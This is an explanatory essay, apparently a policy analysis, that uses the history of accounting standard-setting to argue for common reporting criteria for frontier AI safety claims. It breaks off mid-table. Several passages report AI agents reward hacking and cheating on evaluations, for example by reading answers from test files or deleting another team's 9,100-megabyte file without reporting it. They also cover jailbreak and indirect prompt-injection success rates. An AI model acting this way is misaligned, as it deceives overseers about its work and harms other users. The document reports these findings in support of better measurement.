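# Accounting standard-setters as a model for AI safety disclosure standards

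## What would a standard-setter for AI safety disclosures be for?

An accounting standard-setter writes the rules by which companies measure and report their finances. In the United States, a private board called the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) has written these rules, known as generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), since 1973. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes the rules used in much of the rest of the world. Common rules allow investors to compare one company's profit with another's and give auditors a standard to check the figures against.

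Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish safety claims, which are statements about what dangerous things a model can do, how well its safeguards hold and how the company manages the risk. No organization has yet settled what these claims mean or how a developer should arrive at them, and accounting is one precedent people cite when they ask who could.

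The matter became pressing on September 29, 2026, when President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developer intends) during training and use. An internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives all the reports. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump told reporters that it was morally binding.

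It also came without dates. The White House supplied some on December 3, after its AI task force had met the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by December 31 each company will form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each will have "minimum internal standards" for those controls, according to a White House statement quoted by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, and will aim to convene its board committee. The companies may therefore hire auditors a month before they have standards, and those standards will be internal. The White House set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

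It is unclear what criteria the auditors will use to assess the companies. The signatories have no shared definitions and measurement rules for preparing and checking claims, though they may develop some, since they agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that the auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. Read literally, this means each company would set the criteria for its own audit.

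Two audit executives objected within weeks. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance (an independent party's conclusion on whether a claim meets stated criteria). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained that the accord doesn't specify who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could honor the same commitment with assessments of very different rigor. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, wrote in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible audit market protects the public and keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both firms stand to gain from rules that make their work necessary and keep cheaper rivals out, and Sullivan comes close to saying so. But that interest doesn't invalidate Desai's example, in which an evaluator accepts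 a narrow scope and issues a favorable report, and customers take it for an endorsement of the whole system.

Their complaint is mostly about who audits. Shortly after California passed a law to register AI auditors, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, asked what criteria the inspectors would use (*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, 2026). Without criteria, even a fully independent auditor can only offer an opinion.

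### Four jobs that are easy to confuse

Finance divides the work among several bodies. Suppose a software company sells a three-year subscription on January 1 for $3 million and collects all the cash that day. Under FASB's standards, the company would ordinarily report about $1 million of that as revenue this year, because it earns the money as it provides the service. FASB only writes reporting standards. It has no inspectors and cannot fine anyone.

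The company's auditor then has to check the $1 million. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for how much evidence the auditor needs and what the audit firm must document. Congress created the PCAOB, a nonprofit corporation, in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom frauds. The PCAOB also inspects the firms that audit public companies and can discipline those that do the job badly.

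The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates brokers who sell the company's shares. It is a self-regulatory organization, a private industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members under a government supervisor. FINRA polices conduct, such as whether a broker's advertisement misleads or whether the firm supervises its staff, but has no say in what counts as revenue.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the federal agency with legal authority over what public companies report. It could write the accounting rules itself, but it recognizes FASB's instead. It also oversees the PCAOB and FINRA, and can sue a company that misstates its revenue.

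People who want an accounting-style body for AI often have more than one of these jobs in mind. Gadinis calls for a written set of requirements that frontier developers must satisfy, along with a corps of auditors, and offers accounting as the field that solved the problem. But GAAP doesn't require a company to make a profit, and one that loses a billion dollars complies in full if it reports the loss correctly. A reporting standard for AI safety would likewise specify how a developer counts and presents the attacks its safeguards stop, and someone else would decide whether the resulting figure is good enough for release. The "FINRA for AI" idea, which Gadinis attributes to the Treasury, is a different proposal that concerns conduct.

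*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by staff of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes a related distinction between two kinds of assurance. Compliance assurance checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework, the published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Adequacy assurance checks whether the framework is good enough, a judgment the group thinks the government should never delegate. Both depend on reporting criteria, because an examiner needs to know what the developer measured to tell whether it crossed its own threshold or whether the threshold is too lax.

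### What the law already makes developers disclose

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws on disclosures by frontier AI developers. The state laws place the heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

| Law | Main disclosures by the largest developers | Serious incidents | Required outside audit | Status in December 2026 |
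|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Within 15 days | None | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety framework and other risk documents; filings with the state | Within 72 hours | None | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Safety framework; a report with each new model; filings with the state | Within 72 hours | Annual, from January 1, 2028 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework duty from January 1, 2028 |
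| EU, AI Act | Model documentation, chiefly for regulators and business customers; a public summary of training content | Without undue delay | None in the act itself | Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 |

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a set of amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The agreed changes replaced a test of computing costs with the $500 million revenue test and added an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, according to The National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the bill as introduced would have made developers hire outside auditors, but the final law does not. California's final law has no such requirement either.

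Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the third state AI safety statute on July 6, 2026. It requires an annual audit, which the other two states' laws do not, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). In Europe, the AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, and a separate code of practice provides the details. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) finds much the same obligations in the European, Californian and New York regimes: transparency reports, model cards, risk assessments, governance frameworks and incident reports.

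Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) goes further and describes the three state laws as a de facto national compliance standard. That description is fair for which documents a developer must produce, but much less accurate for what goes into them. The Illinois law defines a catastrophic risk fairly precisely, as a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident involving certain kinds of model behavior. But it lets each developer choose the thresholds that would show a model is capable of contributing to such an incident. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final version, requires the report accompanying a new model to summarize the developer's risk assessments and their results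 in machine-readable form, "to facilitate verification of model claims". A computer could then read two developers' results side by side, but nothing in the bill would make those results comparable.

The Illinois audit does not close the gap. It checks whether the developer complied with the act, and the auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Those standards cover how to plan an audit and gather evidence, but they do not define a dangerous capability or a successful attack. Finding auditors is also a problem. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, a July 2026 column in the Chicago Tribune, observed that the profession the statute describes does not exist.

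California has since tried to create one. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills, CIO Dive reported. Assembly Bill 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with rules on their independence. Senate Bill 813 directs a state agency to write, by January 1, 2028, the criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The criteria apply to the verifiers, and developers don't have to hire one. In the final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods for judging AI systems. The agency must consult working groups on standards and may eventually encourage applicants to adopt common methods. Until it does, the standards for judging AI systems could vary by verifier as well as by developer.

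California's and Illinois's laws both require a developer's framework to describe how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A recognized body could help define that last phrase by issuing common reporting criteria, without new legislation, though a developer could still describe its approach to the criteria without adopting them.

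### What an auditor needs from criteria

Accountants have long been asked to vouch for things other than financial statements. The attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's national association, bar accountants from accepting such a job unless there are suitable criteria that the report's intended readers can see.

The first is relevance, which means that the criteria must bear on the subject. A count of how often a model refuses crude requests for weapons instructions may have little bearing on whether a skilled attacker could get them. Objectivity means freedom from bias, which is doubtful if the developer picks the test questions after seeing which ones its model handles well. Measurability means that two competent testers working separately would reach reasonably similar results, in numbers or in words. Completeness means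 that a claim prepared under the criteria omits nothing that could reasonably be expected to change its readers' decisions.

Accountants ordinarily presume that criteria are suitable when a recognized body of experts issued them after public consultation, but a company may also write its own, and a practitioner may accept them if they pass the four tests. An auditor could therefore examine an AI developer's safety claim against criteria that the developer had written and published, without waiting for a standard-setter, and the conclusion could be sound. If a second auditor did the same for another developer, using that developer's own criteria, readers would have two trustworthy reports but no way to compare the models. A standard-setter would make the reports comparable by issuing criteria for both developers to use.

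Two developers could each announce that their safeguards stop 99% of harmful requests. One might count single attempts, while the other gives each attacker ten attempts and counts the attacker as stopped only if all ten fail.

Suppose each attempt is independent and has a chance *p* of getting through. The chance that ten attempts all fail is then (1 − *p*)^10. For the first developer, *p* is 1%, and 0.99^10 is about 0.904, so roughly 9.6% of attackers who try ten times succeed. The first developer's model therefore scores 99% by its own developer's method but about 90.4% by the second developer's method. The second developer's model scored 99% by that stricter method, which requires a *p* of only about 0.1%.

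| | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Stopped, counting single attempts | Stopped, counting ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 1% | **99%** (the published figure) | 90.4% |
| Second developer | about 0.1% | 99.9% | **99%** (the published figure) |

The two published figures match, but the first developer's safeguards let through ten times as many attempts. The gap widens when attackers keep trying. After a hundred independent tries at the first model, about 63% of attackers would have succeeded at least once.

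One figure can be converted into the other only if the attempts are independent, and they may well not be. If 1% of harmful requests get through every time and the rest never do, an attacker gains nothing by repeating the same request ten times, and the first model scores 99% under either rule. If attackers instead learn from each refusal and rephrase, its ten-attempt score could fall well below the 90.4% expected from independent attempts. The published 99% is consistent with all of these cases, so the developer has to supply the missing information.

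A reporting standard would therefore have to set the number of attempts, or require results for several different numbers of attempts. It would also have to specify who attacks the model and with what tools, where the sample of harmful requests comes from, whether a half-useful answer counts as a success, and which safeguards are running. It might well require the share of harmless requests that the model refused, since a model that refuses everything stops 100% of attacks. FASB makes similar choices about revenue. Many of them are debatable, but they are useful largely because everyone uses the same ones.

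Existing law would probably not distinguish between the two developers. The engrossed Illinois bill forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Without an agreed way to count, either developer's 99% figure could be allowed under the bill.

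## How comparable are developers' safety disclosures now?

The two 99% figures were hypothetical, but real safety results differ in the same ways. Developers pick different tests, run them on different versions of a model and count the outcomes differently. They describe a model's tests and safeguards in model reports, often called system cards. A reader of two companies' reports can usually tell which company disclosed more, but not which model is safer.

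*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much 13 companies disclose, examining the flagship model of each. A company earns a point for each of 100 indicators on which it discloses enough. The indicators cover how the company built the model, the model itself and its use after release. The average score was 40, down from 58 in the 2024 edition, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). Some of the drop may come from changes to the companies and indicators between editions.

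xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 points each. They shared nothing about their models' risks or what they do to reduce them, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*. The article concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritize it. Customers may matter too. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing the resources that go into building a model, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Four companies is a small sample, but business buyers may be asking questions that consumers don't.

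Even these scores are not fully comparable. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) explains that seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, submitted reports for scoring, while the researchers prepared the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. A company that submits its own report can add new information, as developers did on an average of 16.6 indicators in the 2024 edition. A gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores could therefore partly reflect who prepared the reports.

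Developers also earn credit on the index for disclosures whether or not the results can be compared with another company's, so both developers in the 99% example could earn credit for describing their safeguard tests. The models in the sample, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, came out before California's disclosure law took effect, so the scores can't be used to judge what the law has changed.

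Developers' safety frameworks are more alike in their elements than in their vocabulary. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has cataloged the common elements, which include capability thresholds, security for the model's weights and conditions for halting deployment. OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into "High" and the more severe "Critical", while Google DeepMind has used "critical capability level" as its general term for a threshold. If both companies announced that a model had not reached a critical level, they could mean different things.

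### One model, three accounts of its biological risk

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026. Its model report covers biological risk, and two outside organizations have also published results on the subject. They tested the same model within weeks of each other, but their results are hard to compare.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its biology tests by purpose. Some assess whether the model has reached the High level, some whether it has reached Critical, and the rest are for information. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes the company's account of Bio-Probe, an exploratory test. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis.

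Unpublished results are useful because the model cannot have memorized the answers, but a rival developer can't run the test on its own model unless OpenAI shares the material. The sample is also small. Suppose each result supplied one right-or-wrong question and a model answered 70% correctly. The 95% margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way, so a second model that scored 60% might be just as good.

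SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release, and the security company Gray Swan tests models on release. The table compares one biology test from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) with one from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

| | SecureBio | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| What it tested | Whether the model refuses requests for help in evading biosecurity screening | Whether jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safeguards) get help with biological weapons |
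| Version | Several pre-release variants with different safeguards | The released model |
| Time or attempts | 18 days from first access to final report | Chance of success within one attempt |
| Comparison | Earlier models | 54 models in all |
| Result | From rare refusals to complete refusal, depending on the variant | 2.9% |

SecureBio's result depends almost entirely on which variant was tested. A model can refuse a request itself, or separate filters called classifiers can block it. With the classifiers off, an early variant rarely refused the screening-evasion requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. Variants with the full production safeguards also refused every request. OpenAI could therefore have accurately reported a refusal rate of either near zero or 100% for the same underlying model.

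Gray Swan's 2.9% doesn't contradict the 100%, because the two organizations made different requests. Gray Swan marks the measure "lower is better" but sets no passing score, so readers have to judge for themselves whether 2.9% is acceptable.

The choice of version matters just as much in cybersecurity. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted weakness. It turned off the model's cyber safeguards, and its report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), warns that the results do not describe performance in public use. This is a sensible way to learn what a model could do if its safeguards failed, but the result isn't directly comparable with another developer's test of a finished product, which also reflects the effect of safeguards.

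OpenAI's own reports also change from one model to the next. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated September 3, the assessment of severe risks is the tenth chapter and starts on page 71. Eleven weeks later the company had moved it near the front, and Turner found the biology results on pages 7 to 22. The contents list in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) shows that by November the severe-risk assessment also included tests of jailbreaks, which had been in a chapter on robustness in September. The new layout may be better. By contrast, a public company's annual report to the SEC follows a fixed list of items, so an analyst knows where to find the same disclosure each year and at each company.

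### Reporting rules that already exist

The most direct attempt to fix this is STREAM, a standard for reporting evaluations in model reports that Tegan McCaslin, Jide Alaga and colleagues proposed in August 2025. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and started with tests for chemical and biological risks. Under STREAM, a developer should explain how a test relates to a real threat, how the testers built and scored it, which version of the model they used and how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities. The developer should also report the uncertainty in the results, compare them with human performance where possible and explain how the results affected the developer's conclusion about risk.

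A report that followed STREAM would answer most of the questions in the table above. Developers' answers could still differ, because each developer could choose its own test, version and number of attempts. STREAM is also voluntary and gives its authors no power to settle disputes over whether a developer has followed it.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US federal agency the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published similar draft guidance in early 2026 on automated benchmark tests of language models. The draft covers how to choose a benchmark, run it, and analyze and report the results. It is also voluntary and concerns sound testing practice in general, so a developer could follow it closely and still use a benchmark that no competitor uses.

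Government testers have the same problem when they count how often models cheat on tests. NIST describes one kind of cheating as solving a task with information beyond what the testers intended and what would be available in the realistic setting. UK AISI counts a model as cheating when it goes outside a task's scope or does something the rules explicitly forbid. Both used AI tools to search records of the models' actions. NIST asks readers to treat its figures as detections by its current tool, and UK AISI calls its own figures lower bounds. A better detector could therefore raise a model's measured cheating rate without any change in the model.

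Two developers could publish very different scores from identical test runs if only one of them counted passes obtained by cheating. Michael Kouremetis of the security firm Dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three different prompts (*Every Model Cheats*, 2026). Under the baseline prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. Some cheated by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answer from the testing system's own files.

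Cheating accounted for 37.1% of the passes in that study. Kouremetis contrasts this with NIST's finding of cheating in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a well-known hacking benchmark. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only successful runs, the second covers all of NIST's logs, and the models and detection methods differed. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that NIST missed most of the cheating, but it does give reason to doubt a low figure. Kouremetis also notes that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 gave pass rates near 100% on Cybench without an audit for cheating. That omission errs on the side of caution when assessing danger, because uncounted cheating makes a model look better at hacking than it is.

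The prompt also affected how often models cheated. The rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% with the strictest warning against cheating. A standard for such tests would have to specify the wording of the instructions or require developers to publish it.

### Even computing power needs conventions

The state laws' threshold of 10^26 computing operations is difficult to apply because it requires deciding which operations count toward a model's total.

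*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles. The first is to count everything a developer spends on a project, including data preparation and abandoned training runs. The paper's example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported costs below $6 million for its model DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek had trained V3 partly on the outputs of a stronger model, R1, but the figure left out the cost of R1. DeepSeek had stated that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research, but readers could not assume that other companies calculated their costs the same way.

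Two of the principles let a developer leave some computing out of the count. It may exclude the computing behind open models and data that it obtained free from others, because the amount is often unknown and anyone can use those models and data. Regulators might still count the computing behind a model or dataset that the developer itself released recently, say within the past six months. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model, download it again and start counting from zero. A developer may also exclude computing used only to reduce risks to society, so that the rules do not penalize safety testing.

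Suppose a developer's records showed the following, in units of 10^25 operations:

| Activity | Amount | Final training run only | Casper and colleagues' principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Abandoned training runs | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Stronger model trained for distillation | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Original training of another company's open model | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Testing for national security risks | 1 | 0 | 0 |
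| **Total** | | **7** | **12** |

The first method gives 7 × 10^25 operations, below the legal threshold, and the second gives 1.2 × 10^26, above it. California's statute counts the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. It does not mention abandoned runs or models trained for distillation, so lawyers could argue over whether those count.

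The other four principles deal with practice. Developers may use reasonable estimates where exact records don't exist, as accountants do for the fair value of an asset. They should file an itemized report that justifies each estimate and exclusion. Regulators should set separate thresholds for cost and computing because a developer can trade one for the other, for example by replacing expensive human-written data, which needs no computing, with machine-generated data that is cheap but needs a lot. Regulators should also revise the thresholds and counting rules regularly, perhaps every quarter or half-year.

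The exclusion for safety work is probably the hardest to apply. Training a model to refuse criminal requests might also make it better at following instructions. Casper and colleagues would require a justification that an auditor could check, but they accept that gray areas will remain.

They also dispute the guidance of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, which recommends counting only end-to-end training and leaving out discarded branches. They argue that this would let developers omit much of their work. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, because the counting rule decides which developers the law covers. The Forum's members would face fewer duties under a narrow count, while Schreier works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules and funded the other two authors' fellowships.

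### What a common test settles

Gray Swan's tracker, launched in early December 2026, avoids many of these problems because one organization runs the same tests on every model. Its most widely reported test measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent takes a shortcut that appears to complete a task but defeats its purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

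Across 20 models, the cheating rate ran from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan gave both models the same tasks and applied the same definition of cheating, so different definitions can't explain the gap, as they might if Google and OpenAI had each published their own figures. Gray Swan also keeps the test items private so that developers can't train their models on them.

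Small differences between scores are less reliable. The published rate is an average over 25 scenarios, so each scenario can contribute up to four percentage points. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 4.1%, and it could have reached almost that figure by cheating every time in one scenario or occasionally in many. Its gap with GPT-6.2 Astra is 3.3 points, less than one scenario can contribute. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, which covers nearly the whole range between GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1% and Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0%. The tracker is good evidence that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats far more than these models on such tasks, but much weaker evidence for their exact order.

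The ranking also changes with the risk. Google had the worst model on one test, but its Gemini 4 Argon did best on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Attackers had a 2.3% chance of breaking it within 15 attempts, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

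Developers who use the same test also need to agree on how to count the results. In a public competition that Gray Swan ran in November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to try to break the models. About 2.8% of the messages succeeded, and 1,179 participants (26%) managed at least one break. A developer would prefer the first percentage, while a company worried about a persistent attacker might care more about the second. Gray Swan publishes the counts behind both.

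Someone also has to judge whether the test is good. Keeping items private prevents models from training on the answers, but it also means outsiders can't check whether the 25 scenarios resemble the work that companies give their agents. Gray Swan publishes results for each model and environment, which helps. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it sells private evaluations to developers. It also chooses the measures and takes the measurements, two jobs that accounting separates.

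It can also test only the models it can access. OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 includes a section on the company's internal use of the model, which nobody can check by testing the public release. For claims about unreleased models, internal security or whether a company followed its own safety framework, readers still depend on the developer's records and how it chose to report them.

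## How did American companies come to share accounting rules?

In the 1920s, each American company largely chose how to calculate the figures it published, roughly as frontier AI developers do today. No federal agency regulated the reports of publicly traded companies, and state laws rarely required companies to give shareholders audited accounts (Zeff, 2021, *Evolution of U.S. Regulation and the Standard-Setting Process for Financial Reporting*).

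U.S. Steel disclosed more than the New York Stock Exchange's listing rules required, according to *The work of the Stock Exchange*. Less forthcoming companies could leave out the results of businesses they controlled, or combine a one-time gain with ordinary income, which might lead shareholders to expect the same profit the next year. The exchange listed the second practice among the defects it encountered most often, in a letter reprinted in the American Institute of Accountants' *Audits of Corporate Accounts* (1934).

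William Ripley, a Harvard economist, attacked corporate reporting in *The Atlantic Monthly* in September 1926. He argued that shareholders had a right to adequate information and called on the Federal Trade Commission to pursue the matter vigorously. He described a balance sheet, the statement of what a company owns and owes, as an instantaneous photograph of the company's condition. Accountants thought this naive. Companies stated their assets at original cost, replacement cost or an estimate of current value, and readers often couldn't tell which.

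### One company, two results

Suppose a company earned $80,000 in a year before allowing for wear on its factory and a fall in the price of its unsold goods. The factory cost $1 million and should last 25 years. Under the straight-line method of depreciation, the company charges an equal part of the cost each year, or $40,000. Under the sinking-fund method, it charges about $18,000 in the first year, the amount it would have to set aside annually at 6% interest to have $1 million after 25 years.

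The company also holds two unsold products. The first cost $300,000 and would now sell for $240,000, while the second cost $200,000 and would sell for $250,000. The usual rule was to state inventory at the lower of cost or market value. If the company applies the rule to each product, it writes down the first by $60,000. If it applies the rule to the total, it compares a cost of $500,000 with a market value of $490,000 and writes down only $10,000.

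| | Straight-line; each product separately | Sinking-fund; inventory as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings before the two charges | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Depreciation | −$40,000 | −$18,000 |
| Inventory write-down | −$60,000 | −$10,000 |
| **Result for the year** | **$20,000 loss** | **$52,000 profit** |

Accountants accepted all of these methods. The American Institute of Accountants acknowledged that the choice of method could change a year's depreciation charge by 100% or more, and that the details of the inventory rule often determined whether a company showed a profit or a loss.

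A company could also keep the loss out of the year's income by charging the $60,000 write-down to surplus, the part of the balance sheet that holds past profits and some of the shareholders' capital. If the company sold the first product for $270,000 the next year, it would then report a $30,000 gain on goods that had cost $300,000.

The Interstate Commerce Commission, the government agency that regulated the railroads, had already prescribed a uniform set of accounts for them, though even these left the companies some choices. Uniform rules could also become outdated. *Establishing Financial Accounting Standards* (1972), written by reformers within the accounting profession and published by the AICPA, criticized the commission for failing to modernize railroad accounting.

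### The letters of 1932 to 1934

George O. May, the senior partner of the audit firm Price, Waterhouse & Co., feared that Ripley's campaign would end in a government takeover of accounting. In 1926 his firm became the stock exchange's accounting adviser. May also persuaded the American Institute of Accountants, which became the AICPA in 1957, to offer its help. The exchange declined, but changed its mind in 1930, after the crash. By then its own staff had begun to worry about how many accounting methods companies used for the same kind of transaction.

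May then chaired an Institute committee of senior partners from the six largest audit firms. On September 22, 1932, the committee wrote to the exchange with two options. A competent authority could choose detailed rules and impose them on every company of a given class, as regulators had done with the railroads. Or each company could keep its own methods, within broad limits, if it disclosed them and used them consistently from year to year.

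The committee called the arguments against the first option "overwhelming", mainly because few methods were clearly better than their rivals. It also thought the exact method mattered relatively little to an investor who knew what it was and could count on the company to keep using it. That is a fair argument about following one company over time, but it doesn't help much in comparing two. An investor who knew that one company used straight-line depreciation and the other a sinking fund would still need figures that neither had published. STREAM, the reporting standard for AI evaluations, takes a similar approach and has the same weakness.

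The broad limits consisted of five principles:

- A company should not count a profit until it has made a sale.
- It should not use capital surplus, such as money that shareholders paid in, to absorb costs that belong in income.
- Profits that a subsidiary earned before its purchase do not belong to the parent's accumulated profits.
- Dividends on shares of its own that a company holds are not income.
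- A company must show separately what its officers, employees and affiliates owe it.

All five targeted recognizable abuses, and none would have settled the example above. Both columns of the table comply with every one of them.

The exchange took up the principles quickly. In January 1933 it announced that companies applying to list their shares after July 1 would need independent audits. It also asked companies already listed to have their auditors answer six questions, including whether the companies' accounts conflicted with the five principles. Nine leading audit firms agreed with the principles but added that a favorable answer wouldn't mean that all of an audit firm's clients used similar or equally conservative methods. In October the exchange's listing committee concluded that every listed company should follow the principles, or at least tell shareholders when it departed from them.

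It never carried out May's larger proposal, that each company write down its accounting methods and give them to any shareholder who asked. A requirement to disclose accounting policies was still on the profession's agenda forty years later.

The lasting change was to the auditor's report. Auditors had been issuing certificates, which the exchange's president described as certifying the "correctness" of the accounts. In January 1934 the exchange approved a new form of report, in which auditors gave an opinion on whether the accounts "fairly present, in accordance with accepted principles of accounting", the company's position and results. An association of corporate controllers pressed for all audit firms to use the same words.

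Auditors were now vouching for compliance with accounting principles, only five of which had been written down. In 1965 a committee of the profession was still asking, "Where are they inscribed, and by whom?" The White House accord could likewise leave AI auditors vouching for compliance with principles that are mostly unwritten.

### The SEC asks for authority

Congress acted before the new reports were widely used. The Securities Act of 1933 required companies selling new securities to the public to file a balance sheet and a profit and loss statement. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC and gave it the power to set the methods companies used to prepare their reports, including how they valued assets and calculated depreciation.

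The SEC's first chief accountant, Carman Blough, argued that the agency lacked the time and resources to write a full set of rules. The commissioners also disagreed about what to do when a company used a doubtful accounting method but disclosed it in a note. They compromised in April 1938 with Accounting Series Release No. 4, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Substantial Authoritative Support*.

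Under the release, the SEC would presume that a company's statements were misleading if its accounting lacked "substantial authoritative support", whatever the notes disclosed. If the method had such support but the SEC preferred another, the company could keep its method and disclose the difference, unless the SEC had already published its view. So a company that hid an inventory loss in surplus could no longer make up for it with a footnote.

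The SEC could now reject an accounting method without writing a replacement, but someone still had to supply the authority for acceptable methods. Blough had warned accountants in 1937 that the commission would develop uniform procedures if they did not, according to *The Work of the Special Committee on Research Program* (Zeff, 2001). The Institute responded by enlarging its Committee on Accounting Procedure, which began issuing bulletins in 1939.

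### Two part-time bodies

The committee had 21 members, all certified public accountants. Apart from two to four academics, they worked for audit firms and served part-time. They took up problems one at a time and issued 51 bulletins over twenty years. The bulletins eliminated some questionable practices, but the committee rarely chose between widely used methods, and when it did recommend one, it didn't forbid the others.

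Zeff traces the committee's paralysis to disagreements among the largest accounting firms. Arthur Andersen & Co. wanted the committee to force companies to account for the same transaction in the same way. Price Waterhouse and Haskins & Sells thought managers should choose the methods that suited their circumstances. The firms also disagreed about whether accounts should reflect current prices instead of historical costs, and the SEC blocked change on that question.

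Blough, by then the Institute's research director, passed on other complaints in a 1958 memorandum. Critics said that the committee was slow and that members went back to their firms for instructions, so partners who had not heard the discussion made the decisions. Blough doubted that members often defended a method merely to please a client. But Weldon Powell of Haskins & Sells, a committee member, told colleagues that year that he wouldn't support a bulletin changing accounting procedures unless he knew his clients favored it.

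Leonard Spacek, the head of Arthur Andersen, publicly accused the committee of yielding to industry pressure and proposed a court of accounting principles. The Institute investigated, cleared its committee within six weeks and then tried to expel Spacek. It later put him on the panel, chaired by Powell, that designed the committee's replacement.

The Accounting Principles Board took over in 1959. Its designers expected scholars to establish the basic assumptions of accounting first, and the board to derive its rules from them. The SEC Historical Society's *Accounting Principles Board* recounts that the board rejected the first such studies as "too radically different" from current practice. The board then went back to solving one problem at a time.

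| | Committee on Accounting Procedure, 1939–1959 | Accounting Principles Board, 1959–1973 |
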